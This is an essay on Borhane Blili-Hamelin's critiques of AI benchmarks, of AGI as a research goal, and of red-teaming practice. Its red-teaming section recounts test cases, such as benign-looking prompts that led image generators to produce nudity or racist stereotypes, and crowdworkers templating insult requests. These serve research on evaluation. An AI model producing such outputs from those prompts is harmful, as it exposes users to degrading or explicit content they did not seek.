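# Borhane Blili-Hamelin on AGI-focused AI safety and the evaluation of present harms

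## Who Blili-Hamelin is and what the dispute is about

Borhane Blili-Hamelin trained as a philosopher and works on how people test AI systems and who gets to decide what counts as a fault in them. With various co-authors, he has criticised benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to rank AI models. He has also criticised current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a wide range of tasks) and the habit of treating AGI as the goal of the whole field. He also works on red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a system fail.

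These criticisms bear on a dispute about what AI safety research should be for. Much of this research starts from what a very capable future system might do, while Blili-Hamelin's papers start from choices that researchers and companies are making now, such as which tasks to measure and whose idea of harm to use. He has not brought the criticisms together in one published statement, so any account of his overall position is partly a reconstruction.

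### Career

Blili-Hamelin holds a PhD in philosophy from Columbia University. Two undated profile pages, both titled *Borhane Blili-Hamelin*, from the Brown Institute and Data & Society, list him as taxonomy lead at the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and an officer of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), the nonprofit that runs it. AVID is an open catalogue of AI failures. According to the OECD's *AI Vulnerability Database* entry, it combines a classification scheme with a store of individual cases, which contributors tag by domain (security, ethics or performance) and by the stage of development they concern. One case from 2022 records gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, supported by two reports that measured the bias in different contexts, with different data and metrics. Maintaining such a scheme means deciding, case by case, what belongs in a list of failures,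 a question that also comes up in his research.

The Brown Institute for Media Innovation gave him a Magic Grant to study whether red-teaming could help communities recognise and prevent harm from generative AI. He coordinated AVID's part in a public red-teaming event, supported by the White House, at DEF CON 31, a large computer security conference held in 2023. He has worked as a senior consultant at BABL AI, where, according to Data & Society, he audited clients' compliance with US and European regulations and standards.

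In the podcast episode *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025), dated 9 March 2025, Blili-Hamelin said he had started that week as a data scientist at TD, a Canadian bank. He added that the AGI paper under discussion predated the job and had no connection with it, and that his opinions were his own. It is unclear whether he still works at TD. Neither profile page mentions the bank, but both are undated and may have been written before the move or be out of date. The proceedings version of the AGI paper, from later in 2025, gives his affiliation as ARVA. This is consistent with his remark that he did the work before joining TD, but it doesn't establish where he worked by then.

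### Four terms

AGI has no agreed definition, and much of Blili-Hamelin's writing is about this disagreement. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed the coffee test, in which a machine must walk into an average American home and make a cup of coffee. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A program could do a great deal of well-paid office work and still fail the coffee test because it can't physically make coffee. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) deliberately offer no definition of their own, because they are writing about the dispute over the term.

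This is still unresolved. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test.

A benchmark combines a set of data with a metric, a rule that turns a model's performance on some task into a score. In a school spelling test, similarly, every pupil gets the same words, the teacher marks every answer by the same rule, and the marks put the class in order. Machine learning rankings often appear on public leaderboards, which researchers compete to top. The score can also depend on how the test is set up, so someone has to choose which result to use to describe the model. When the organisation ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on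 ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, the model scored 62.7% under the standard set-up. With an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9%, according to the AGI Society.

Red-teaming came to AI from the military and cybersecurity. A shopkeeper who asks a friend to try to steal something, to find out which alarms don't go off, is red-teaming the shop. With generative AI, testers mostly type requests and look for answers the system should not have given. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Project had experts question five leading language models about elections to see whether the models would produce misinformation. In the broader sense of the term, people can also red-team a plan or an organisation.

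Sociotechnical evaluation examines a system together with the people, organisations and settings around it. For example, when someone uses a social network's messaging feature to harass a stranger, the feature is working as its engineers intended, so a test of the software alone would find no fault. An evaluator also has to look at the users, the moderators and the company's rules for handling complaints. Most chatbots have a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and a report button, but an industry practitioner interviewed for *Experimental Publics* (Metcalf, Singh and Blili-Hamelin, 2025) complained that nobody outside the companies knows how the clicks affect the model's retraining. Putting test questions to the chatbot would not reveal this, because it depends on what the company does with the clicks.

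### The main works and how he came to them

Four publications carry most of the position:

- September 2022, and at the FAccT conference in June 2023: Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Making Intelligence*, compared IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks and argued that ethical values enter into the design of both.
- January 2024: Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sorted existing definitions of AGI by the social and political choices behind them.
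- 9 February 2025: Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events to examine how people are adapting red-teaming to generative AI.
- February 2025, and later that year at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML): Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen authors in all, argued that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their guiding goal.

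*Experimental Publics*, on the public's role in testing generative AI, followed in April 2025. He also co-wrote a 2024 paper, led by Shayne Longpre, proposing a "safe harbor" for outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith. These researchers have no legal protection in the United States and, as *Experimental Publics* notes, can lose their accounts or be sued. All of this work first appeared between September 2022 and April 2025, before the September 2026 announcements that AGI had arrived.

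Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that AGI had not been very salient to him until fairly recently. He was drawn to the topic after he and Leif Hancox-Li noticed that criticism of AI evaluation resembled criticism of research on human intelligence. They were looking at what a researcher has to assume before measuring any capacity, namely where the capacity begins and ends, which tasks stand in for it, and why those tasks matter. They were not asking whether machines think like people or how to measure general intelligence in a machine. They were surprised that critics of AI evaluation, working on their own terms, had reached the same conclusions as critics of intelligence testing.

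Blili-Hamelin took up AGI at the prompting of Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, who in the spring of 2023 proposed gathering a large group to think about the topic and write a critical position paper. The paper appeared nearly two years later. By his own account, Blili-Hamelin already had a view about measurement when he came to AGI, and he treats AGI as an especially bad case of problems he finds all over AI research. On the podcast he stressed that every scientific failing the paper connects with AGI also exists without it.

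### The ethics versus safety divide

Commentators often sort people who worry about AI into two camps. The ethics side prioritizes the harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit, the mistreatment of workers and the growing power of a few companies, and stresses that these harms fall hardest on people who are already badly off. The safety side prioritizes the danger that developers will build autonomous systems nobody can control, which at worst could lead to human extinction. According to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures, including the heads of leading American laboratories, signed a statement in 2023 asking the world to take that danger as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement over how likely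 such systems are. The safety side expects them to become possible if progress continues, while the ethics side thinks this negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in values. The safety side gives great weight to the number of people at stake, including future generations, and the ethics side to those who now carry the heaviest burdens. The names describe the camps poorly, since biased policing threatens the safety of the people it affects and concern for future generations is itself an ethical view. Both camps want stronger regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously enough.

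*Making Intelligence* appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Bristow and colleagues observe that people sometimes use the conference's name as a label for the ethics camp. But publishing there is weak evidence of what Blili-Hamelin thinks about extinction, so it isn't enough to place Blili-Hamelin in that camp. The joint papers raise a separate difficulty.

### Attributing joint work

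Blili-Hamelin wrote all four main works with others. His part in them was certainly large: in each, he shares an equal-contribution credit with one co-author, Hancox-Li in the first two, Ranjit Singh in the red-teaming report and Christopher Graziul in the ICML paper. It is fair to assume that he stands behind their main claims. But the credits do not show who wrote or insisted on which passage, and they can be misleading. Hancox-Li is listed third on the ICML paper, without the mark of equal contribution, but Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that Hancox-Li had asked not to be a lead author and had played an enormous part in the last stretch of writing, especially on the section on bad science.

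In the same conversation, three of the ICML paper's co-authors differed in emphasis in ways the paper does not show. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, described AGI as a story that lets powerful people advance the technology they already want. Eryk Salvaggio, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, called it a form of faith and urged policymakers to treat it as a political proposal. Blili-Hamelin said he had been surprised by how many accounts of AGI he found "incredibly thoughtful", and that a focus on the concept did not in itself make such work unrigorous or unimportant to him. He objected that the word's vagueness lets people skip a needed argument about which priorities AI research should serve. When Hendrix asked what policymakers should take from the paper, Blili-Hamelin suggested that they stop looking for exciting stories and ask what kind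 of consensus they need, and when they need it.

The podcast is therefore the main source for what he himself emphasizes, but it is a lightly edited conversation about one paper, with two co-authors taking part. He also spoke briefly while moderating a Data & Society panel on the red-teaming report, where he described a red-teaming mindset as one that "brings curiosity to uncovering how best practices can go wrong", which is a wider idea than typing hostile requests into a chatbot. *Experimental Publics* falls between his own remarks and the work of a larger group, since it has only three authors, who state that its views are theirs and not those of the larger team behind the red-teaming report.

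It is sensible to credit a joint claim to all its authors, and to credit Blili-Hamelin alone only with what he has said under his own name. Sixteen people made the claim that AGI should not be the field's guiding goal, while the warmth towards some accounts of AGI is his own. It is reasonable to infer from his work as a whole that his criticisms of benchmarks, AGI and narrow red-teaming form one position, since the question of who decides what matters comes up in all of them, but he has not said this explicitly.

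## The argument from intelligence tests to AGI as a research goal

Blili-Hamelin's case against AGI as a research goal starts from tests of human intelligence. Three of the joint papers each supply a part of the reasoning. Put together, they run like this:

1. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that describes and evaluates at the same time. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li start from this idea in *Making Intelligence*.
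2. Nobody can measure a thick concept without making value choices, for instance about which abilities count. This also comes from *Making Intelligence*.
3. Benchmarks and definitions of AGI therefore contain value choices. *Making Intelligence* covers benchmarks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend the point to AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence*.
4. Researchers who treat AGI as a shared technical goal hide those choices. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue this in the ICML paper of 2025.
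5. The field should therefore state specific goals, and many of them, as the ICML paper recommends.

Readers can test the philosophical claims about thick concepts against examples. The claim that talk of AGI hides value choices is about how researchers behave, so it needs evidence of that behavior.

### Intelligence as a thick concept

Calling a colleague open-minded describes how they tend to respond to new evidence and also expresses approval of it, whereas calling them tall only describes them. "Health" is also a thick concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. The World Health Organization defines it as "a state of complete physical, mental, and social well-being", and nobody could apply that definition without some view of what living well involves.

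Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that to call one person more intelligent than another is to praise that person while purporting to state a fact. Researchers who want to measure intelligence have to decide which abilities belong to it, and experts disagree about this even within a single culture. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, the two authors trace the disagreement to differences in values and interests, which would mean that more data alone won't end it.

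Some psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by using statistics. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman inferred from this pattern a hidden factor, which he called *g*. If intelligence is *g*, nobody needs to decide which abilities are admirable. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that *g* covers only the most general level of ability. Psychologists also study narrower abilities, such as working memory, and disagree about how many there are and where each one ends. There are also long-standing worries that *g* changes with the set of tests. And psychologists defend IQ tests by pointing out that scores predict health, schooling and careers, which people care about.

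This reply shows that statistics can't remove every value choice. It does not show that IQ findings are mere opinion, and the authors don't claim that they are. They hold that once researchers have decided what to measure and why, they should be neutral and judge the results only by the evidence.

### Value choices in benchmarks

The designer of an AI benchmark has to pick tasks and, if the benchmark yields a single score, decide how much each task counts. SuperGLUE, a test of how well models understand English, averages the scores from eight tasks. A later benchmark, HELM, tests whether models can detect toxic language, which SuperGLUE does not. HELM's designers openly present their choice of tasks as a judgement about what matters to society.

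The choice of weights alone can reverse a ranking. In the following invented example, two models are tested on coding and on advice for people who look after a sick relative.

| | Coding | Care advice | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total, weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 84 | 72 |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 73 | 79 |

A software company might prefer weights that put model A ahead, and a carers' charity might prefer weights that favour model B. We can't determine by measurement which weights to use. Taking a plain average is also a choice, since it weights the two tests equally, and it puts B ahead by 77.5 to 75. Model A leads only if coding counts for more than five-ninths of the total.

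This point has limits. If A had beaten B on both tests, it would have led under any weights. A designer can also leave the scores separate, and HELM reports several metrics for this sort of reason, although someone still had to choose which abilities to test. Once everyone has agreed on the weights, it is a fact that A scores 84.

Researchers also make value choices when they judge whether a benchmark is valid, meaning that it measures what it is meant to measure. A good score should predict something outside the test, and someone has to choose what that is. For example, people in different countries disagree about which remarks are toxic, so the designer of a toxicity test must decide whether to follow the standards of one culture or several.

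Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also worry that benchmarks can act as self-fulfilling prophecies. If a school gives more resources to pupils with high IQ scores, those pupils may do better later because of the resources, and the test will look more accurate than it was. In AI, seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involved matching sequences, which suits transformers, the design behind today's language models. They ask how far this helped transformers win out over other designs. They can't answer because nobody has put comparable money and effort into the alternatives, so it remains a reasonable suspicion that GLUE helped.

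### Three choices in definitions of AGI

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by the choices behind them, including whether to measure intelligence by economic value. OpenAI's charter uses this measure, as does a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. An AI that was excellent at settling quarrels between neighbours could fail this test because that skill earns little money. In their Levels of AGI framework, Google DeepMind researchers reject economic value as the only standard because people also value other things.

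Another choice is whether AGI needs a body. Wozniak's coffee test requires one, while the Levels of AGI framework excludes physical tasks without explanation. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors find this puzzling, because physical tasks seem no harder to score than mental ones. The exclusion would allow a company to announce AGI while its systems could do none of the physical work of a plumber or a nurse.

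Researchers also have to choose between individual and collective intelligence. Most benchmarks test one model alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes the combined intellectual ability of all humanity when he compares people with machines. A laboratory trying to match a whole society might build something quite unlike a chatbot, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that such a system is hard to picture.

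"Levels of AGI" seems at first to have a more modest aim, which is to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and tracking progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the best language for one of these purposes may not be the best for another. Someone who prioritizes preventing extinction and someone who prioritizes reducing present harms might also want different scales for assessing risk. This criticism is correct but fairly mild, because people who disagree about a great deal can still find a shared scale useful.

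None of this is yet an objection to AGI. The authors say explicitly that they see value-laden assumptions as choices about which people can legitimately disagree, not as a flaw.

### The six traps and three recommendations

The objection comes in the ICML paper, where Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe six "traps", obstacles to choosing good research goals that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

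- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and wrongly suppose that they agree on a goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts and loose experimental methods, adopted in pursuit of AGI, worsen the problems AI research already has with rigour.
- Presuming value-neutrality: people present a goal as purely technical or scientific when it also involves political, social or ethical choices.
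- Goal lottery: researchers adopt a goal because of incentives, circumstances or luck, without adequate scientific, engineering or social reasons for it.
- Generality debt: developers rely on the flexibility of their tools to put off important decisions, including what the tools are for.
- Normalized exclusion: the field leaves out communities and experts who could help to shape its goals.

Some of the paper's examples are persuasive. It cites press reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had signed an agreement under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. OpenAI's public definition includes no such figure. The paper uses this case as an example of exclusion, but it is an equally good example of the illusion of consensus, since even one company seems to have been working with two definitions. The paper also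 identifies eight different things that machine-learning researchers can mean by "generality", from the variety of tasks a system performs to whether its performance surprises people.

There is less evidence that AGI makes these problems worse. Blili-Hamelin grants that the scientific failings also occur without AGI, so the case depends on AGI adding to them. The authors write that the vast majority of references to AGI fall into the illusion of consensus when they uncritically repeat claims about it, but the authors give only examples, not a count. They also don't compare research that aims at AGI with other AI research. One way to do this would be to check whether papers framed around AGI state testable hypotheses less often than similar papers that never mention it. A vague goal plausibly encourages vague experiments, but without such a comparison we don't know how much.

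The authors recommend that researchers be highly specific about their scientific, engineering and social goals. They also want the field to be pluralist, pursuing many worthwhile goals by many routes, which in practice could mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of devoting most of it to AGI. Finally, they want more people to help set goals, including users, data annotators, experts from other disciplines and people the research affects.

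The authors address AI researchers, who would find the recommendation about computing power hard to carry out. As the authors point out, a few large technology companies hold much of the computing power that AGI efforts use. An academic convinced by the paper can change their own research topic but not how a company uses its data centres.

### Whether a better definition would be enough

Health is also a thick concept, by the authors' own account, yet hardly anyone thinks that doctors should stop pursuing it. So showing that AGI is value-laden can't be enough to reject it as a research goal.

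In the slides for their conference talk, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that contested ideas aren't a problem "unless people ignore these tensions", and their paper mentions privacy and fairness as concepts about which disagreement can be healthy. Medicine also has a contested concept, health, as its general aim, but it may differ from AGI research in how researchers use that concept. Medical researchers measure specific outcomes, such as five-year survival in a cancer trial or blood pressure in a trial of a blood-pressure drug. They don't forecast the year in which medicine will achieve health, and people argue openly about difficult cases, such as whether deafness is a disorder.

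Perhaps AGI could work in the same way. This is close to the objection that Blili-Hamelin and his coauthors take most seriously in their ICML paper, that AGI is a good goal and merely needs a better definition. They say that the Levels of AGI researchers arguably reduce the illusion of consensus by separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks. They also concede that they "cannot rule out the possibility" of efforts that avoid the traps while keeping AGI as the goal. Blili-Hamelin likewise told Hendrix that he found many accounts of AGI thoughtful.

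Blili-Hamelin and colleagues still give three reasons for preferring their own position. One is that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with specific and plural goals. This reason won't persuade anyone who wants a unifying vision and doesn't already accept the recommendations. The authors also qualify it in a footnote, saying they don't reject unifying goals in principle and that something like the climate crisis may call for strong consensus.

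They also argue that AGI has acquired a cultural meaning that no definition can control. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound like answers to every need, and interested parties can attach utopian hopes or dystopian fears to the term to support their demands for money and power. I think this is the strongest of the three arguments, since it would hold even with an excellent definition. But it is a reason to be careful with a word, and a researcher could accept it and pursue the same goal under a plainer name.

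Finally, the authors suggest that if the field wants one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. This is hard to reconcile with their demand for specificity. "Benefit" is at least as thick a concept as "intelligence", and every company trying to build AGI can say it shares the goal. The authors answer that there are established ways to test whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers, and that fair, democratic procedures could settle what counts as a benefit. That may be so, but a defender of AGI could equally promise good tests and fair procedures for settling what counts as intelligence.

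A proposal from February 2026 shows how hard it is to get rid of the value choice. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues agree that AGI has no settled meaning and want to replace it as the field's guiding aim. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. For example, Magnus Carlsen seems brilliant at chess only compared with other people, and an ordinary computer program can easily beat him. They also argue that, with limited resources, a system that concentrates on a few tasks will usually outperform one that attempts all of them. They propose aiming instead for AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new skills.

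This is more specific than most definitions of AGI, and researchers can measure learning speed. But they have to measure it on particular tasks, and a model might learn to write software quickly but learn to comfort a patient slowly. Someone would then have to weight the learning times, just as the scores were weighted in the invented example. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined "utility" or said how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and societal agreement as candidates, call the choice largely separate from their argument, and leave it to others. Blili-Hamelin and his co-authors consider that choice the main thing to discuss. The proposal also keeps a single guiding aim for the field, although Goldfeder and colleagues dislike uniformity in research as much as the ICML authors do.

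### What the events of 2026 show

On the podcast in March 2025, Margaret Mitchell told Hendrix that organisations would soon declare that they had reached AGI, because so much money had gone into it. The announcements of September 2026, which came without a definition or a test, fit her prediction well. They are also a very clear example of the illusion of consensus described in the ICML paper.

The criticism of benchmarks has gained support from inside the industry. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, became a standard measure of how well models write code. OpenAI, which had released this version of the test, explained why it had stopped reporting scores in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Its reviewers examined 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In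 one case, the hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions, a sign that the models had seen them in training.

About 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. The research group Epoch AI's page of its own results for the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These errors fit the ICML paper's criticism that benchmark scores are a poor guide to performance in real use, partly because test material leaks into training data.

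The episode gives less support to the argument about values. A test that rejects a correct solution is faulty whatever one's politics, and OpenAI found the faults by having engineers check the work. The episode also counts somewhat against the hope that specific goals will protect researchers from bad science. "Fix this reported fault in this program" is about as specific as a goal can be, and three experts had reviewed every problem before the benchmark's release, yet some of the tests were still faulty.

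Results in mathematics support a different conclusion. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Specialists certified the proof as correct a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the hypothesis itself and not a similar statement, and several separate programs to check the proof. Williams also reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution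 to Navier–Stokes, another famous problem, that was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

After this, it is no longer reasonable to treat claims of broad capability as mere hype. The ICML paper didn't go quite that far, but it did describe models as "allegedly experts in everything", and that scepticism is now hard to defend, at least in mathematics. Claude, which contributed to the proof, is a general-purpose model that people also use for office work and programming. Its contribution is therefore some evidence against the view of Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect specialised systems to win, although they allow that a general system may succeed by developing specialised parts.

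The proof does not help anyone define AGI. Mathematicians agreed on what would count as proving the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone did it, so the Lean and Mathlib communities could determine in a day whether the proof was correct. There is no such agreement about what would count as AGI. A model that helps prove the hypothesis would still fail the coffee test, and whether that failure matters depends on which definition of AGI one chooses.

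## Red-teaming and who decides what counts as a failure

People who test chatbots often disagree about what counts as a failure. An industry practitioner whom Singh and colleagues call Emily described a failure as a case where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". That definition doesn't specify which human, and much of Singh and colleagues' red-teaming report is about that question.

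### How the researchers studied red-teaming

ARVA and the research institute Data & Society produced the report together over a year and a half. The researchers attended three public events: the one at DEF CON in August 2023, the AI Democracy Projects' election test in January 2024, and a February 2024 event in the Greenwood District of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The Tulsa participants looked for flaws in a language model and tried it on practical tasks, such as planning a business launch. The researchers also reviewed the published literature and held semi-structured interviews with 26 people, including company staff, academics, hired testers and students.

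They found their first interviewees through their own networks and asked those people to suggest others. This is a reasonable way to collect a range of opinions, but it can't show how common each opinion is, and they don't claim it does. They were also close to their subject. ARVA had helped to host the DEF CON event, and one interviewee, the artist Eryk Salvaggio, later co-wrote the ICML paper on AGI with Blili-Hamelin. Still, several interviewees disagree with the authors, and the report quotes them at length. Its evidence about companies is now rather old, since all but one of the people it quotes were interviewed in 2023.

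### What prompting finds and what it misses

Singh and colleagues found that most red-teaming of generative AI follows four steps. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, who may be employees, outside experts or members of the public. They give the group access to the system and invite it to find or provoke bad behaviour. They then analyse the results so that developers can correct faults and test later models for them.

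The third step is usually interactive prompting, in which testers type a request, read the answer and adapt their next request. The authors think this is valuable. A generative model can produce an almost unlimited range of outputs, and its developers don't fully know what is in its training data or what customers will do with it. The designer of a fixed test has to think of a problem in advance, whereas a tester who gets a strange answer can follow it up.

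But prompting tests only the model. Red-teaming in other fields draws on three older families of methods, and the first two cover much more than the technical system. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions from patients just home from surgery. In alternative analysis, someone makes the strongest case against the prevailing view, as the Catholic Church's devil's advocate once did. A colleague might argue that nurses should phone the patients instead. In a simulation, staff act out a situation, or imagine that the plan has already failed and work out why. They might realise that nobody reads the chatbot's conversations at weekends. In a vulnerability probe, testers put the system under extreme or hostile conditions, for example by asking it about a double dose of painkillers in badly misspelt English.

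Interactive prompting is closest to the vulnerability probe. A team that only prompted the chatbot could test it for months without noticing the problem with weekends. Will Pearce, a cybersecurity practitioner, told the researchers that his job as a red-teamer "was not to attack models" but to tell an organisation that it needed a risk assessment.

Some people do use the wider methods on generative AI. In 2023, researchers at the RAND Corporation played attackers planning a biological attack, and compared the plans they made with and without a language model. Singh and colleagues observe that experts on deliberate attacks tend to pay more attention to such methods than experts on harm to ordinary users do. They suggest this may be because the existing methods are easier to adapt to attackers. Access is probably another reason, since outsiders can type prompts into a public chatbot but can't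 run a simulation with a company's staff without an invitation.

### Two public experiments

At DEF CON, participants tested models from eight major developers for 21 kinds of vulnerability, including factual errors, bias and misdirection. The organisers scored the event like a capture-the-flag contest, a computer security format in which players compete to solve set challenges. They later released a dataset of conversations in which people had got the models to produce harmful content.

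One participant, a community college student who chose the name GNAReddy for the report, asked a model about her small home town in India. It gave a general answer with no details about the place. An engineer in California would probably not have thought of that test, which lends some support to the idea that a wider range of testers finds a wider range of faults.

The organisers had nevertheless fixed the 21 categories in advance, and the developers had already built the models. A participant who mainly worried that a benefits office might use such a model at all would have struggled to turn that worry into a winning prompt. Another student, whom the authors call Zuri, liked the idea of a more open evaluation but suspected that companies were harvesting people's data while appearing to listen to communities.

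Dropping the categories might not have been better. Paras, who works on responsible AI at a company, said that a list helps testers cover known problems, but that they then tend to report examples from the list. When Anthropic hired crowdworkers to test a model in 2022, it let them judge for themselves what was harmful. They could earn more by working faster, so some wrote one template for requesting insults and kept changing the target. Anthropic's payment scheme had influenced the results even though its instructions were open-ended.

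The Adversarial Nibbler challenge, which began in July 2023, asked participants to find safe-looking prompts that led text-to-image programs to produce unsafe pictures. One prompt, about people eating fried chicken and watermelon, produced racist stereotypes of Black people. Prompts containing the words "full body", "beach" and "ocean" produced nudity. Someone planning a picnic or a holiday brochure could type similar words, so a system can do harm without anyone attacking it.

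The challenge shows that this can happen, but not how often, because the participants were looking for such prompts. David, an academic who audits algorithms, similarly said that a model's tendency to draw every nurse as a white woman may matter less if nobody asks it for pictures of nurses. Paras said, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." David wanted researchers to follow up pre-release testing by studying real users after release.

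People also disagree about some failures more than others. Nearly everyone thinks a model should not leak private information, but many disagree about what makes its pictures fair. In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of multiracial German soldiers from the Nazi era. Most observers blamed a hidden technique that added diversity terms to users' prompts so that, for example, pictures of chief executives would not all show white men. An attempt to correct one failure had caused another, and people then argued partly about whether the original bias needed correcting. More testing could have caught the images before release, but it would not have settled that argument.

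### What the authors propose

Singh and colleagues want red-teaming to become an "ongoing collective sociotechnical inquiry" in which people experiment with many methods. They also want the public to have influence before a system exists, and they want developers to be accountable for what they do with the findings.

The case for letting people influence a system earlier is strong. Most practitioners in the study thought red-teaming worked best shortly before release, after the other checks, when the system's purpose is clear. By then it is expensive to change much. Peter, an auditor, said that findings might contribute to fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, but would not justify spending millions of dollars to retrain a large one. People who first see a system at this stage can hardly ask for more than adjustments. The study compares their position to that of social media users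 who flag a post, because in both cases a company turns a complaint into a label in a dataset.

The report contains much less about how the public would exercise this earlier influence, and not everyone in the study wanted it. Samantha, a government expert on AI risk who had helped organise a public event, thought people don't care about the details of design and "just want to be protected".

There was more agreement that developers should act on what testers find. David had taken part in a company's exercise and never learned whether his findings changed anything. Pearce called red-teaming something of a waste of time if developers have no process for using the results. The authors therefore ask companies to measure how serious a problem is, reduce it and disclose it.

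They also propose a standard for judging harm, a "reasonable expectation of safety". It depends on whether a person expected to be safe, for instance because they used the system as its rules allow, and on whether the public in a democracy would consider that expectation reasonable. Their example is Jake Moffatt, who booked flights with Air Canada in November 2022 after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot wrongly suggested that he could claim a bereavement fare afterwards. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of its website against another.

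Moffatt's case is easy because the tribunal could compare the chatbot's answer with the airline's policy. The standard would be harder to apply to Gemini's pictures because members of the public expected different things. The proposal relies on public deliberation for such cases, so its success depends on whether deliberation can work.

### Why openness may not be enough

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that most people would be no better off if developers simply published the value choices they make and let people object. They draw on Ahmad Elabbar's work on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Elabbar reports that developed countries supplied 89% of government reviews of the panel's summary for policymakers. Even if the panel explained every choice behind its emission figures, readers would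 need to understand carbon accounting to see how a different choice would have served their country better. Blili-Hamelin and his colleagues think that definitions of AGI raise the same problem, and conclude that the people affected need to take part in making the choices.

One might object that someone who can't follow the carbon accounting won't be much help in a meeting about it either. The authors accept that specialist expertise is "indispensable", and they don't want a referendum on every technical question. They point to elected representatives and to citizens' assemblies, in which selected members of the public debate an issue, as Ireland's did on climate change. Unlike a published document, an assembly can give its members time and expert help. A participant in the Tulsa event complained that most people there were beginners and compared the event to giving caviar to a baby. If that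 is right, useful participation will require a lot of teaching, which someone will have to fund.

The philosophical basis for this is John Dewey's view of democracy as a form of organised intelligence. Dewey thought democratic methods bring conflicts between people's interests into the open so that everyone can examine them. Elizabeth Anderson, whose work on values in science also informs the argument about intelligence tests, develops the idea with a study of community forestry groups in India and Nepal. Women were the main users of the forests, but some groups admitted only one person per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. Excluding women made the groups less effective as well as less fair.

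So there are two reasons to include people. They may know something the experts don't, and they are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, even if they find no new faults. But Dewey and Anderson are writing about institutions that have votes and laws, and that must revise their decisions when enough people object. The participants at DEF CON had no such power over the eight developers, so the argument supports assemblies and regulators more directly than it supports public testing events.

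### Three objections

Some security professionals deny that prompting a chatbot is red-teaming. Pearce said that much of it is scanning for ordinary faults that developers should have caught before release, while real red teams look for what nobody has considered. Singh and colleagues agree with much of this and also think that prompting alone is too narrow. But they don't want the profession to settle the dispute with a fixed definition, because red teams exist to question standard procedures. Later work suggests that the dispute has continued. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes a similar complaint that current efforts concentrate on technical flaws in models and have lost touch with cybersecurity practice, and *Organization Matters* (2025) describes the boundaries between red-teaming, auditing and content moderation as increasingly blurred. The name does matter in one respect, because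 when a company announces that it has red-teamed a product, the public may imagine a thorough examination of the company even if testers only spent an afternoon prompting the product.

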